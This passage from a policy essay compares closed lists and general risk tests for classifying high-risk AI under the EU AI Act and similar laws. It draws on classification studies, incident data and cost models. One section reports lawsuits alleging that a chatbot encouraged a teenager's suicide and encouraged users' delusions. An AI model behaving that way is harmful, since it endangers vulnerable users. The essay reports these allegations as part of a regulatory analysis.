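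One entry resembles a catalog, covering judgements or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as" hiring and loan screening. A ministry or court could extend it to tenant screening if it found that tenants depend on the result much as borrowers do. The government can also add entire fields by presidential decree, without new legislation.

A Korean firm must consider in advance whether its system is high-impact. A firm that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the classification, and the ministry can consult experts. This comes close to an advance ruling, which would remove one of the main objections to case-by-case tests. But the firm decides whether to ask, so the procedure helps cautious firms more than it helps people affected by careless ones. If the ministry later challenged a firm that had not asked, it would presumably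 have to show both that the system belonged to a listed field and that it could have a significant effect.

| Law | Who classifies first | Who has to justify what | What happens in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider | The provider must show that a listed system meets a condition and does not profile | The system stays high-risk |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency using the system | The agency must document why a presumed use is not high-impact | A presumed use stays high-impact; the agency judges other uses itself |
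| Colorado's 2024 law | The developer or deployer | The attorney general would have to prove that the system is high-risk | The firm can go ahead but risks enforcement |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The developer or firm offering the system | The ministry would presumably have to show both the field and the effect | The firm can ask the ministry |

These differences matter most for products near the boundary. Suppose a program summarises each job applicant's CV in five lines, without a score or a recommendation. The recruiter reads the summaries first and may not open every CV. In the EU, the provider would have to argue that choosing what to include is a procedural or preparatory task and that the program does not evaluate the applicants. Since the Commission interprets the exception narrowly, a careful provider would probably treat the program as high-risk. An American agency could more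 easily conclude that a summary was not the principal basis for its choice. Colorado's 2024 text would probably have covered the program, because the summary was AI-generated content about a person that could alter the outcome, but the attorney general would have had to prove it. A Korean firm could ask the ministry whether the program was covered before selling it.

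## What a list misses and what it catches without need

The EU's filter can take a harmless system out of the high-risk category, but the Act has no similar way to add a dangerous one that Annex III and the product rules both miss. Some uses are missing because lawmakers never thought of them, and others because lawmakers considered them and left them out. An oversight counts against lists in general, since it shows that drafters failed to foresee a danger. A deliberate omission may show only that critics disagree with the drafters about what is dangerous, and a legislature that shared the drafters' views could have written them into a general test.

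### Companion chatbots

The companion chatbot is the clearest omission, because none of the eight areas in Annex III describes a product that keeps someone company. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first annual review of the list, examines the related case of self-help chatbots, which offer emotional support but aren't sold as medical devices. It concludes that most of them fit none of the listed uses.

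The exceptions produce some odd results. The list includes emotion recognition, but only from biometric signals. A companion chatbot that infers its user's mood from voice or face would be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed messages probably would not. The European Commission's draft guidelines also classify a chatbot as high-risk if it judges how urgently someone contacting an emergency mental health service needs help. If the same person describes the same crisis to a companion chatbot, that classification does not apply, even though no human may ever see the message.

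American families have gone to court over harms of this kind. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 against the maker of ChatGPT, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicide and that the company's safeguards were inadequate. In later lawsuits, other families allege that it also encouraged delusions. The allegations concern a general assistant rather than a product sold as a companion, but nothing in Annex III resembles the conversations they describe.

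The omission was probably an oversight at first, since the European Commission drafted the list in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That explanation is weaker now, because negotiators had about a year after ChatGPT's release to add an entry, and the Commission decided in its 2026 review to wait for more evidence. It argued that other provisions already cover part of the danger, because medical device law applies to chatbots sold as treatment, the Act bans the most harmful manipulation, and providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine. That disclosure seems unlikely to help someone who already knows the companion is a machine and has become dependent on it anyway. The bans may deal with the worst products, but they leave those that do moderate harm to many people.

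### Omissions in finance and insurance

Lawmakers plainly considered finance, and some omissions there are deliberate, such as the exclusion of software that scores only companies' credit. The European Commission's draft guidelines extend this exclusion to systems that assess people who guarantee a company's loan. Suppose a baker's company can get a bank loan only if she guarantees it herself. A system that assesses her creditworthiness as guarantor is not high-risk under the draft, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. Yet if the company fails, the bank may pursue her savings or her home. The law protects people's rights, so excluding companies makes sense, but excluding guarantors looks like a side effect. The Commission could still correct it in the final guidelines.

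Checks for money laundering are outside the credit entry too, unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness. The law enforcement entries cover only systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, so a system that an accounting firm uses to screen its own clients would presumably be outside the list, even if a false alert led the firm to turn away an honest client. The omission was deliberate, at least for public bodies, since the Act's preamble specifically excludes the administrative work of financial intelligence units, which analyse reports of suspicious transactions.

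The insurance entry is harder to explain. It covers life and health insurance but not car or home insurance, which is defensible if losing health cover is worse than losing car cover. But within health insurance, it covers only assessing risk and setting prices. Software that sets a patient's premium is high-risk, while software that helps decide whether the insurer will pay for the patient's operation is not. The Commission accepts that handling claims can affect how people benefit from their insurance, but treats it as a separate activity.

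Setting a price is a high-risk use in health insurance but not in lending. The credit entry does not cover software that only calculates an interest rate, even if it relies on someone's credit score. Yet an unfair mortgage rate could easily cost a family more than an unfair insurance premium, so the difference is easier to explain as an accident of drafting than as a judgement about danger.

The list only partly covers tenant screening. Respondents to the Commission's 2025 consultation complained that the list did not clearly cover it. The draft guidelines have since classified a credit score as high-risk when landlords use it to decide who gets housing. Software that ranks applicants by their references or past disputes, without judging whether they can pay, still seems to fall outside the list.

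The review rejected some other suggestions for lack of evidence. One member state wanted to add software that helps authorities grant licences for driving, firearms or explosives, but the European Commission found little sign that these uses were dangerous enough. It promised to monitor debt collection. About a fifth of the 547 respondents proposed adding to or extending the list, but this may understate dissatisfaction, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as content with it.

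### What recorded incidents reveal

The Commission also compared the law with real incidents. It examined all 3,791 entries from January 2024 to May 2025 in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which draws mainly on news reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or were adequately covered by other EU laws, such as copyright and data protection law. About 10% involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, which the product rules probably cover. The Commission also set aside incidents that disclosure duties probably address, and risks that had not yet harmed anyone.

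The Commission examined the remaining 30% or so more closely. Two thirds of those incidents concerned practices that the Act bans or that might deserve a ban. The other third, roughly 380 incidents, fell under one of the eight areas in Annex III. A "substantial portion" involved listed uses, such as scanning CVs or flagging housing benefit claimants for fraud. The Commission judged others, including cameras that detect traffic offences, less serious than anything on the list. But a "considerable number" did not clearly match any specific use listed under their area. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns using fake videos and images. The Commission gave no percentages for this last step because the summaries in the database were often too short to classify precisely.

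This method can reveal a missing use within an area but is poorly suited to finding a missing area. The Commission checked an incident against the list of uses only if it fell under one of the eight headings, and a conversation with a companion chatbot normally would not. The Commission does not have to review the headings until August 2028. News reports also favour visible harms, such as a fake video of a politician. People whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never know, so a low number of reported incidents involving a listed use does not show that the entry is unnecessary.

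Other researchers have used language models to sort incidents by the Act's levels of risk. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview*, which classifies reports from the public AI Incident Database, 26% of incidents are high-risk and 5% involve banned practices. In an earlier version, the *AI Incident Tracker*, the shares were 35% and 3%. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,000 incidents, but its model's risk levels matched those of human experts in only 54% of test cases. These projects sort incidents by level rather than by use, so they cannot identify which entries are missing from the list.

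Even a reliable figure would need careful interpretation, because an incident outside the high-risk category is an error of coverage only if the high-risk duties could have helped to prevent it. Fraud and deepfakes make up much of the AI Incident Database, and about half of its incidents were intentional. Putting every video generator in the category would oblige honest providers to document their data and test their products, but criminals would be unlikely to comply.

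### How many systems are high-risk

People who think the list is too broad often point to the size of the category. The Commission estimated in 2021 that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study funded by the Bavarian government, found a much higher figure for German start-ups. Of the 559 firms it could classify, 142, or 25.4%, had at least one high-risk use. The study collected descriptions of 2,451 uses from the websites of 628 firms. Five language models classified each use by majority vote, and human reviewers then checked the results.

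The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German start-ups, but the two figures measure different things. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk. The institute counted firms and classified each by its riskiest use, so a start-up with three harmless products and one high-risk product counts as high-risk.

The firms in the study had an average of 3.9 uses each, so the 559 classified firms would have had about 2,180 uses in total. If each of the 142 high-risk firms had only one high-risk use, 6.5% of uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If every use at those firms were high-risk, and they had an average number of uses, the share would be about 25%. The true share could be anywhere between the two, so the study's result for firms is compatible with the Commission's estimate for applications.

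The study may overstate the share of high-risk firms because the researchers ignored the filter, which would presumably remove some of the 142. It may also understate the share, which would rise to about 34% if all 69 unclassified firms turned out to be high-risk. The sample contains only young firms with AI at the centre of their business, so it leaves out the large companies and public bodies that build systems for themselves.

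*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested the Commission's 2021 draft on a database in which German companies and researchers describe their own AI projects. Two computer scientists and a lawyer classified 514 projects and found 160, or 31%, to be high-risk. Most of these were high-risk because of the product rules, and 98 were medical devices. Only 25 projects, just under 5% of the total, were high-risk because of the list of uses. Entries in the database were voluntary, and it did not systematically include government systems, to which much of Annex III applies. Negotiators later extended the list, for example to insurance. The result is now mainly useful as a warning that a large high-risk category does not necessarily mean that the list of uses is over-inclusive, since older safety laws may account for most of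 the category.

None of these studies measures over-inclusion. To measure it, researchers would need to know how many of the products classified as high-risk are harmless, and they cannot learn that from a website. A category containing a quarter of all products could be too large or about right, depending on how many of those products are dangerous.

### The cost of a needless label

A 2021 study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues, quoted by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, estimated that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000–319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one high-risk product. Median total funding for start-ups in the institute's risk groups ranged from €1.4 million to €2.4 million, so a start-up facing those costs would spend between 9% and 22% of all its funding on one product.

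The estimate is uncertain because it predates the final text of the Act and because the cost depends heavily on which kind of conformity assessment a product needs. It also overstates the waste from over-inclusion. A careful provider would have done some of the testing anyway, and where a product is dangerous, the money pays for protection. The waste is only the extra spending on harmless products, plus whatever users lose when a firm abandons a useful product to avoid the expense.

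Some entries catch systems that many people would think harmless. The European Commission would treat software that invites people to preventive screening, such as mammograms, as high-risk if it also checks whether they are eligible. Software that only identifies people who need preventive care is outside the list, as long as nobody uses its output to decide who gets access. The Commission has a point, because a faulty eligibility check could leave out someone with an undetected tumour. But the harm is much smaller if the software only adds invitations to those a clinic already sends, and it would still be classified as high-risk.

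### Would a general test have done better?

A general test would very probably cover software that decides health insurance claims, since being refused treatment is a serious harm under almost any definition. It would probably also cover the assessment of the baker's guarantee, because an assessor could consider what she stands to lose. It might not cover the screening software if that software only adds invitations. On these examples, the test does better than the list.

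The companion chatbot is a less clear case. Its provider would have made the first decision and would have had a financial reason to find no significant risk. In May 2026 the provider could have pointed out that the Commission itself wanted more evidence. The test would have helped mainly afterwards. An authority persuaded by new evidence could have reclassified the product without waiting for legislators to amend the list, though too late for users who had already been harmed.

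For hiring tools, a general test could spare the provider of a well-designed product the cost of compliance. But the provider of a badly designed one would also claim that its product was safe, and an authority with few staff might believe it. A general test can't reduce over-inclusion without some risk of under-inclusion, so the choice between a list and a test depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

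Suppose that 100 products share the same use and 30 of them are dangerous. Needless compliance costs €250,000 per product, roughly in line with the estimate above. If the use is on the list, all 100 must comply. Under a general test, providers and authorities identify 20 of the dangerous products, miss the other 10, and wrongly include 10 harmless ones.

| | Errors under the list | Errors under the test | Cheaper option |
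|---|---|---|---|
| Use on the list | 70 harmless products included (€17.5 million) | 10 harmless products included (€2.5 million) and 10 dangerous ones missed | The list, if each missed product does more than €1.5 million of preventable harm |
| Use not on the list | 30 dangerous products missed | 10 harmless products included (€2.5 million) and 10 dangerous ones missed | The test, if each missed product does more than €125,000 of preventable harm |

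The list therefore works best for uses that lawmakers foresaw and that can do great harm, since it covers every dangerous product within those uses. If lawmakers overlooked a use, even an unreliable test is better than no test once the harm exceeds a modest amount. This supports keeping the list and adding a general test for everything else, as the American memorandum on federal agencies does.

Such a backstop has its own cost, because it would apply to every unlisted product, and most of those are harmless. If there were 10,000 other harmless products and providers or authorities wrongly classified 1% of them as high-risk, 100 more products would comply needlessly, at a cost of €25 million. The test would then be worth adding only if each missed product did more than €1.375 million of harm, eleven times the earlier figure. Lawmakers could reduce that cost by limiting the test to certain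 fields, as South Korea does, but they would then have to foresee the right fields and might leave out companion chatbots again.

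## How consistently people classify the same system

Comparing the errors of a list with those of a general test is simplest if everyone can tell which products are on the list. This clarity is the main expected advantage of a rule, but few researchers have tested it on the AI Act, and their studies are small. Some studies measure whether people feel sure of their answers, some whether people agree with one another, and some whether the answers are right. These results aren't interchangeable, because two compliance officers can confidently agree on a wrong answer.

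### The 42 systems that nobody could place

In March 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation, the appliedAI Initiative, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies were using in functions such as purchasing, marketing and accounting. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it judged 19 of them (18%) to be high-risk and 44 (42%) to be low-risk, and thought one might be banned. It could not classify the other 42 (40%), so the true high-risk share in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

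These figures are outdated because they are based on drafts of the Act. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which publishes the individual results, also warns that they ignore the filter and come mainly from industry. The reasons for the doubt are less outdated than the percentages.

Most of the doubt concerned a few provisions. Law enforcement accounted for 13 of the 42 unclear systems, the product rules for 12, and employment and critical infrastructure for five each. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk and one was unclear, whereas seven out of ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

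A single word or phrase often caused the difficulty. The draft covered AI that would "allocate tasks" to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, and appliedAI could not tell whether this included call-centre software that sends each caller to the most suitable agent. It also could not rule out a spice company's chatbot that suggested recipes to suit the user's tastes. Most readers would probably have ruled out the chatbot because the entry appeared under the heading "employment", so part of the 40% reflects how literally the classifiers read the text.

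The term "safety component" caused more serious problems. Cameras beside a railway line photographed passing freight wagons, and software checked the pictures for damage. The software was not part of the train or the track, but if it missed a broken part, the wagon might keep running. Whether it was a safety component depended on what counted as part of the product. Another firm sold software that finds weaknesses in computer networks. The software had the same purpose everywhere, but it might be high-risk at a waterworks and low-risk at an accounting firm. The draft did not make clear whether the provider could settle the classification by refusing to sell to waterworks.

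The phrase "on their behalf" in the law enforcement entries also caused doubt. Banks look for money laundering because the law obliges them to, and appliedAI could not tell whether that counted as acting on behalf of law enforcement. Yet its examples of systems that were probably high-risk included software that monitors a bank's transactions for money laundering. If one team can treat the same kind of product as both probably high-risk and unclear in a single report, two firms working separately could easily reach different answers.

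The study probably overstates how often a provider would be unable to classify its own system. The system descriptions were short, and appliedAI acknowledges that more detail, which a provider would have, might have resolved some cases. The study also records only one team's doubts, so it doesn't measure how often independent classifiers disagree. It does contain a hint of disagreement, since European officials told the team that most of the unclear systems could turn out to be low-risk, while the team expected cautious companies to treat them as high-risk.

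Legislators can remove some of this doubt by adding detail. In late 2022, national governments proposed stating that components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components, which would have settled the case of the network software. The definition of "safety component" itself was harder to fix, and lawmakers were still rewriting it in the Digital Omnibus of 2026.

### Seventy-eight practitioners and a decision tree

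Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people without legal training apply the final Act. They turned its classification rules into a web-based decision tree and tested it on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The tree first covers whether the Act applies, whether the system is an AI system, and whether the Act bans it. It then covers the product rules, the listed uses, the four filter conditions, the profiling override and, finally, the disclosure duties. At each step, users could open definitions, worked examples, the text of the law and an expert's contact details.

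In the first phase, 11 employees each classified a real system from their own work while at least two researchers watched. Many struggled with the definition of an AI system, and "safety component" again caused trouble. The machinery law defines the term differently, so an engineer who knew that law could apply the wrong definition without noticing. On the question about banned practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended purpose, which often led them to the wrong answer.

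The question about regulated products was harder still. To answer it, a user has to know whether any of 20 EU laws covers the product, and whether that law requires an outside body to check it. Schnitzer and colleagues concluded that this takes more legal and technical knowledge than most practitioners can reasonably be expected to have. The product rules look like the most rule-like part of the Act, since they refer to fixed laws with fixed procedures. But a rule can be transparent without being accessible, in Diver's terms, if it has a definite answer that few people can find.

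In the second phase, 67 employees used the tool alone. Afterwards, 21 said they had found particular questions difficult, and nine named the question about regulated products. Definitions and examples were the most popular kinds of help. Only six people opened the expert's contact details, although in the survey the group rated having an expert available as the most helpful feature.

These findings don't show how many people got the right answer. In the second phase, the researchers recorded clicks, time and opinions, but had no answer key. They also couldn't measure agreement, because the participants brought their own systems. The 46 people who reported no difficulty may include some who were confidently wrong, like the engineer with the machinery definition. In the first phase, half of those who answered a follow-up survey said they felt confident using the tool without help, even though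 researchers had been there to answer questions.

Schnitzer and colleagues compare the Act with the EU's law on medical devices, which also sorts products into classes by fixed criteria. They find the medical device law less uncertain and suggest that this may be because it builds on decades of practice under an earlier law. If they are right, some of the confusion about the Act will fade as authorities and courts decide cases. Their participants also worked without the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines or the new definition of a safety component, so participants in a repeat of the study today might well have less difficulty.

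### What happens when the first question is about harm

An earlier experiment did measure agreement. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) asked seven people with a legal background and nine without one to sort eight AI systems into the four risk levels in a draft of the EU AI Act. Four systems were "obvious" cases that the draft covered, such as a spam filter, and four were borderline cases from the academic literature. Each participant classified four systems with only the text of the draft, then the other four with a decision tree.

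The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Even tentative conclusions usually require an alpha of at least 0.67.

| | Draft text only | With the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Agreement on the obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on the borderline cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

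The gain in accuracy is tiny. Each percentage is a share of 32 answers, so participants gave 23 correct answers with the tree, up from 21, with one more from the legal group and one more from the others. They always used the tree second, so practice might explain the gain. The low agreement is more striking. Alpha never rose above 0.51, even on systems that the draft law covered directly and among the legal participants.

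On the borderline cases, agreement fell almost to chance when people used the tree. The most likely cause is its first question, a general test of harm that asks whether the system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values". People answered this question very differently, and anyone who answered no skipped the questions about listed uses.

In *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, the thesis on which the article builds, Hanif (2023) describes how participants classified a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to help with their treatment. Most participants called it high-risk when they classified it without the tree. With the tree, those who saw significant harm mostly called it unacceptable and those who saw none called it limited-risk, so high-risk no longer had a majority. One lawyer thought even a spam filter could do significant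 harm, because of the personal data it reads, and worked through the rest of the tree before placing it in the lowest level. Another participant believed all AI poses significant risks and put transcription software in the banned category.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people disagree when asked an open question about harm, but it doesn't prove that they would agree if given a list. The participants also disagreed about terms such as "vulnerable groups". Software that predicts reoffending was on the draft's list, but some of the lawyers considered it banned because they thought former offenders were a vulnerable group whom the law protected from exploitation. Each system got only eight answers under each method, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the figures noticeably.

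### Do language models agree with people?

Language models can classify far more systems than 16 volunteers can, and their answers often match those of experts. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a model and human experts gave the same risk label to 90% of 138 uses of AI. The model called the other 14 low-risk, while the experts thought they had too little information about them. In the 2026 study of German start-ups, a vote of five models matched the final human label 89.6% of the time, but the reviewers had seen the models' answer before giving their own. These models erred in the other direction, labelling 49 firms high-risk that reviewers considered low-risk, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe.

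*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that looks up the relevant legal text before answering. The system scored 0.85 out of 1 on high-risk cases, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score is less impressive because the examples were artificial: a language model wrote all 339 scenarios, with instructions to make each one fit a given category. Such scenarios are likely to resemble the ranking tool more than the railway cameras.

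The best evidence on the vaguer parts of the Act comes from *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tested whether models judge compliance with the duties for high-risk systems as people with legal training do. Agreement between the ten models and the human annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.86, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Those duties are mostly standards, so standards do not always lead to widely varying answers when everyone judges the same documents. These figures cannot be compared directly with Hanif's because the task and the measure of agreement were different.

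Newer models would presumably do better than these, most of which are over a year old. If most providers consulted the same model, they would also classify similar products alike, however the law was worded. But those consistent classifications could still be wrong. For example, a model that treats missing information as a sign of low risk would make the same mistake for every firm that described its product briefly.

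### Nursing homes and the case for broad standards

The best-known evidence that standards can be applied more consistently than rules comes from nursing homes. *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), by John and Valerie Braithwaite, compared inspections in Australia and the United States. Australian inspectors applied 31 broad standards, such as providing a homelike environment and respecting residents' dignity. American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules, many of them precise. The Australian ratings were more reliable, even though the standards were less precise.

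They attribute this to the number of rules. No inspector can keep 500 requirements in mind during a visit, so each concentrates on some and overlooks others, and two inspectors may find different faults in the same home. The whole set can therefore produce erratic results even if each rule is clear. With 31 standards, Australian teams could consider every one, talk to residents and staff, and argue about the rating.

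Part of this explanation applies to the AI Act. The provider of a hiring tool can go straight to the entry on recruitment instead of checking all 25 listed uses with equal care. Overload is more likely under the product rules, where a provider has to search 20 separate laws. The practitioners at the large company had the most trouble with these rules.

The Australian inspectors also had advantages that AI providers lack. They visited the homes in teams, shared a professional understanding of good care, and did not profit from a favourable rating. The Braithwaites' evidence is therefore more relevant to how consistently authorities would apply a general test than to how well firms could predict the result. Even if the inspectors agreed perfectly, a home's owner might not have predicted their rating.

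Researchers could test consistency on AI systems by comparing how US federal agencies label similar software. The agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which they classify themselves under memorandum M-25-21. Two agencies could label similar software differently without being inconsistent, because one may rely on the output more than the other. A fair comparison would need more detail about how staff use the software than a short inventory entry is likely to contain.

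### A closed list with open terms

The AI Act's list is closed, which determines who may extend it, but many of its terms still require judgement in each case. How predictably people can apply an entry depends mostly on its wording. The recruitment entry is close to a pure rule when applied to a product that ranks applicants. "Safety component" is more like a standard, because people must consider the facts to decide what it means for railway cameras or a gas boiler. Gasiola and colleagues argue that legislators assessed risk in the abstract when they drew up the categories, but providers and deployers still have to assess it when they classify their own systems.

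A similar pattern appears in the duties that follow classification. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three categories. They agreed most on duties to keep documents and least on requirements that took expert judgement to link to an AI-specific risk.

A legislature that wants consistent answers therefore has to check each entry separately. It could test a draft on a sample of providers and officials, as Diver proposed. If nearly everyone agrees about hiring tools but not about "safety component", only the second term needs more work. To evaluate the rival approach fairly, researchers would need to have a matching sample classify the same products under a general test of risk, which none of these studies did.

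Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, because their participants opened examples more often than any other kind of help. The Commission's draft guidelines now largely provide one. But they are long, and the nursing-home research suggests that more detail makes answers more consistent only if people can find the part that applies to them.

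## How lists and tests keep up with new technology

Official examples describe products that existed when officials chose them. The law usually responds to a new technology after a delay, known as regulatory lag. A closed list is especially prone to this lag, while a case-by-case test covers an unforeseen product from the day it goes on sale, at least in principle. The Swedish data protection authority, for instance, could apply the GDPR's general test to facial recognition in a classroom without waiting for anyone to add schools to a list.

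EU lawmakers tried to shorten the lag by making the European Commission review Annex III every year and letting it amend the list itself.

### Reviewing and amending Annex III

*Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the list of uses needs to change, and to send its assessment to Parliament and the Council. The Commission must review the eight area headings by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

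Article 7 allows the Commission to change the list through a delegated act, which amends parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. The Commission can add a use only if the system is intended for one of the eight existing areas and its risk of harm is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It considers factors such as the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes and how much harm it has done or could do. In its first annual review, the Commission says that novelty or public concern is not enough and that the risk must be "demonstrable and comparable".

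This comparison keeps the list consistent, but the result can depend on which entry is used. When the Commission judged traffic cameras less serious than the listed uses, it compared them with the law enforcement entries and relied mainly on the milder consequences of administrative offences. The comparison might have been harder with an entry from another area, such as software that sets health insurance premiums.

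To remove a use from the list, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. If hiring tools rarely made serious mistakes once the duties applied, the Commission would have to find out whether the technology had become safe or whether the duties were keeping it safe, in which case removal would reduce protection. An over-inclusive entry is therefore likely to stay on the list for a long time.

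According to the Digital Omnibus, as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, either institution can block a delegated act within three months, or six if one of them asks for an extension. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

| Way of updating the law | What it can change | Who can stop it |
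|---|---|---|
| Revised guidelines | Examples and interpretations | Nobody has a veto, but the Court of Justice can disagree |
| Delegated act | Uses within the eight areas; conditions of the filter | Parliament or the Council |
| New legislation | The areas themselves, the product rules and the bans | Parliament or the Council, since both must agree |

The limit to eight areas has a constitutional explanation. The EU treaties let legislators delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and deciding that a new area of life needs protection is hard to call non-essential. The limit also fits the argument that elected representatives should decide which harms are serious.

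The Commission can add systems to the list only in areas the list already covers. It could probably add software that decides health insurance claims, because the area of essential services already includes health insurance. It could not add companion chatbots in general, even with overwhelming evidence of harm, because they belong to none of the areas. To cover them, it would have to propose legislation. It could do so before 2028, but legislation would take longer than amending the list.

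### What the first review concluded

The Commission submitted its first review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It proposed no change to Annex III, only further monitoring of uses such as companion chatbots. Many national governments had told the Commission that amendments would be premature, because the duties did not yet apply and the classification guidelines were unfinished.

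By late November 2026, the Commission had apparently not used its power to amend the list in Annex III. The Digital Omnibus changed other annexes but not this one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, discussed AI companions on 16 November as a possible subject for its advice. A second annual assessment is due in 2026.

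The European Commission's reasons for waiting are partly circular. It wants practical experience with the high-risk duties before it extends them, but the duties for listed uses do not start until December 2027. Even then, most of the experience will concern systems already on the list, because the Act requires providers to monitor performance after sale only for high-risk systems. The Commission encourages national authorities to watch for dangerous systems that fall under an area heading but match no listed use. That may help with tenant screening, but it does little for products outside all eight areas.

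The evidence also becomes outdated while officials study it. The Commission consulted governments and the public between May and July 2025, and its analysis covered incidents only up to the end of May. By the time the review appeared, the newest incident in the analysis was almost a year old.

In the same review, the Commission found that the Act's bans did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Only legislators can add a ban, and they did so in the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, the two institutions signed it in July 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December. The full legislative procedure was faster here than the annual review has been for any high-risk use. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Few politicians would defend such software, and legislators had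 to finish the package before August anyway because it postponed deadlines due that month.

### The value of waiting

Delay can be sensible. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) compares adopting a law to making an investment. Lawmakers spend money and effort now in the hope of later benefits, and they cannot recover what they spent if the law turns out to be useless. The journal version warns that politicians can misuse calculations of net present value, which add up a law's expected benefits and subtract its costs. A positive result shows that passing the law today is better than never passing it, but passing it next year, when lawmakers will know more, might be better still.

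Suppose, again with hypothetical figures, that adding an entry to the list costs €20 million in drafting and compliance, none of it recoverable. There is a 50% chance that the products are dangerous, in which case the entry would prevent €10 million of harm a year for five years. Otherwise it would prevent none. If legislators act now, they can expect €25 million of benefits for €20 million, a gain of €5 million. If a year's delay would settle whether the products are dangerous, they can wait and add the entry only if they are. The entry would then bring €40 million of benefits over the remaining four years for €20 million. Since there is a 50% chance of this, the expected gain from waiting is €10 million, twice the gain from acting now, even though acting now would also be worthwhile.

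The two options are equal when the possible harm is €20 million a year, and acting now is better when it is greater. At €30 million a year, acting now gives an expected gain of €55 million and waiting gives €50 million, because the harm during the year of delay outweighs the money saved by avoiding a useless entry.

Fagan and Khan identify four conditions that favour delaying a rule in Parisi and colleagues' model: the cost of lawmaking cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is growing, and its immediate benefits are small.

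Meyers (2025) warns in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* that a firm may spend heavily on a product it expects to fall outside the high-risk category, only for the Commission to add the use to the list and ruin the business case. Meyers therefore wants the Commission to use this power, under Article 7, cautiously for now, and to explain in advance whether and how it might change the law's scope. Under a general test, investors would face a similar risk with less warning, because an authority could reclassify the product without amending the law.

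Waiting may not reduce uncertainty. A year of study may answer a question about this year's chatbots just as their makers replace them with agents that also read the user's email and make purchases. If the technology changes faster than officials can study it, waiting delays protection by a year and may leave them no better informed.

The argument for waiting depends on the immediate benefits of acting now being small, which they are not when many people already use a dangerous product. The Commission refers to the "increasing proliferation" of AI companions. The argument is much stronger for personalised learning software that people use to teach themselves. One government had asked about this software, and the Commission found little evidence of high risk and no recorded incidents.

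### How often to update a list

After legislators adopt a list, they face a similar choice about how often to revise it. Each update costs money, but an older list misclassifies more systems.

Suppose that 10,000 new systems appear each year and each classification mistake costs €100,000. The list's error rate rises by 2 percentage points a year as technology changes, and a €20 million update returns it to its starting level. One year after an update, the list produces 200 more mistakes a year than it did at the start, and these extra mistakes cost €20 million a year. After two years, they cost €40 million a year.

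If legislators update the list every T years, the annual cost of the extra mistakes rises steadily from zero to 20T million euros before each update, so it averages 10T million euros a year. The updates cost an average of 20 ÷ T million euros a year. The total is lowest when these two averages are equal, which happens when T is the square root of (2 × 20 ÷ 20), or about 1.4 years. In general, the cheapest interval in years is the square root of (twice the cost of an update ÷ the yearly increase in the annual cost of mistakes).

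| Years between updates | Extra mistakes per year | Updates per year | Total per year | Total if technology moves four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €5 million | €40 million | €45 million | €60 million |
| 0.7 | €7 million | €28 million | €35 million | €57 million |
| 1 | €10 million | €20 million | €30 million | €60 million |
| 1.4 | €14 million | €14 million | €28 million | €71 million |
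| 2 | €20 million | €10 million | €30 million | €90 million |
| 4 | €40 million | €5 million | €45 million | €165 million |

If technology moves four times as fast, the cheapest interval between updates falls only by half, to about 0.7 years, because more frequent updates also cost more. At the original speed, updating every year or every two years costs only about €2 million a year more than updating at the best interval. Waiting four years is expensive at either speed.

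On these figures, the Act's annual review cycle is close to ideal, provided that the Commission amends the list when necessary, since a review that doesn't change the list doesn't reduce the error rate.

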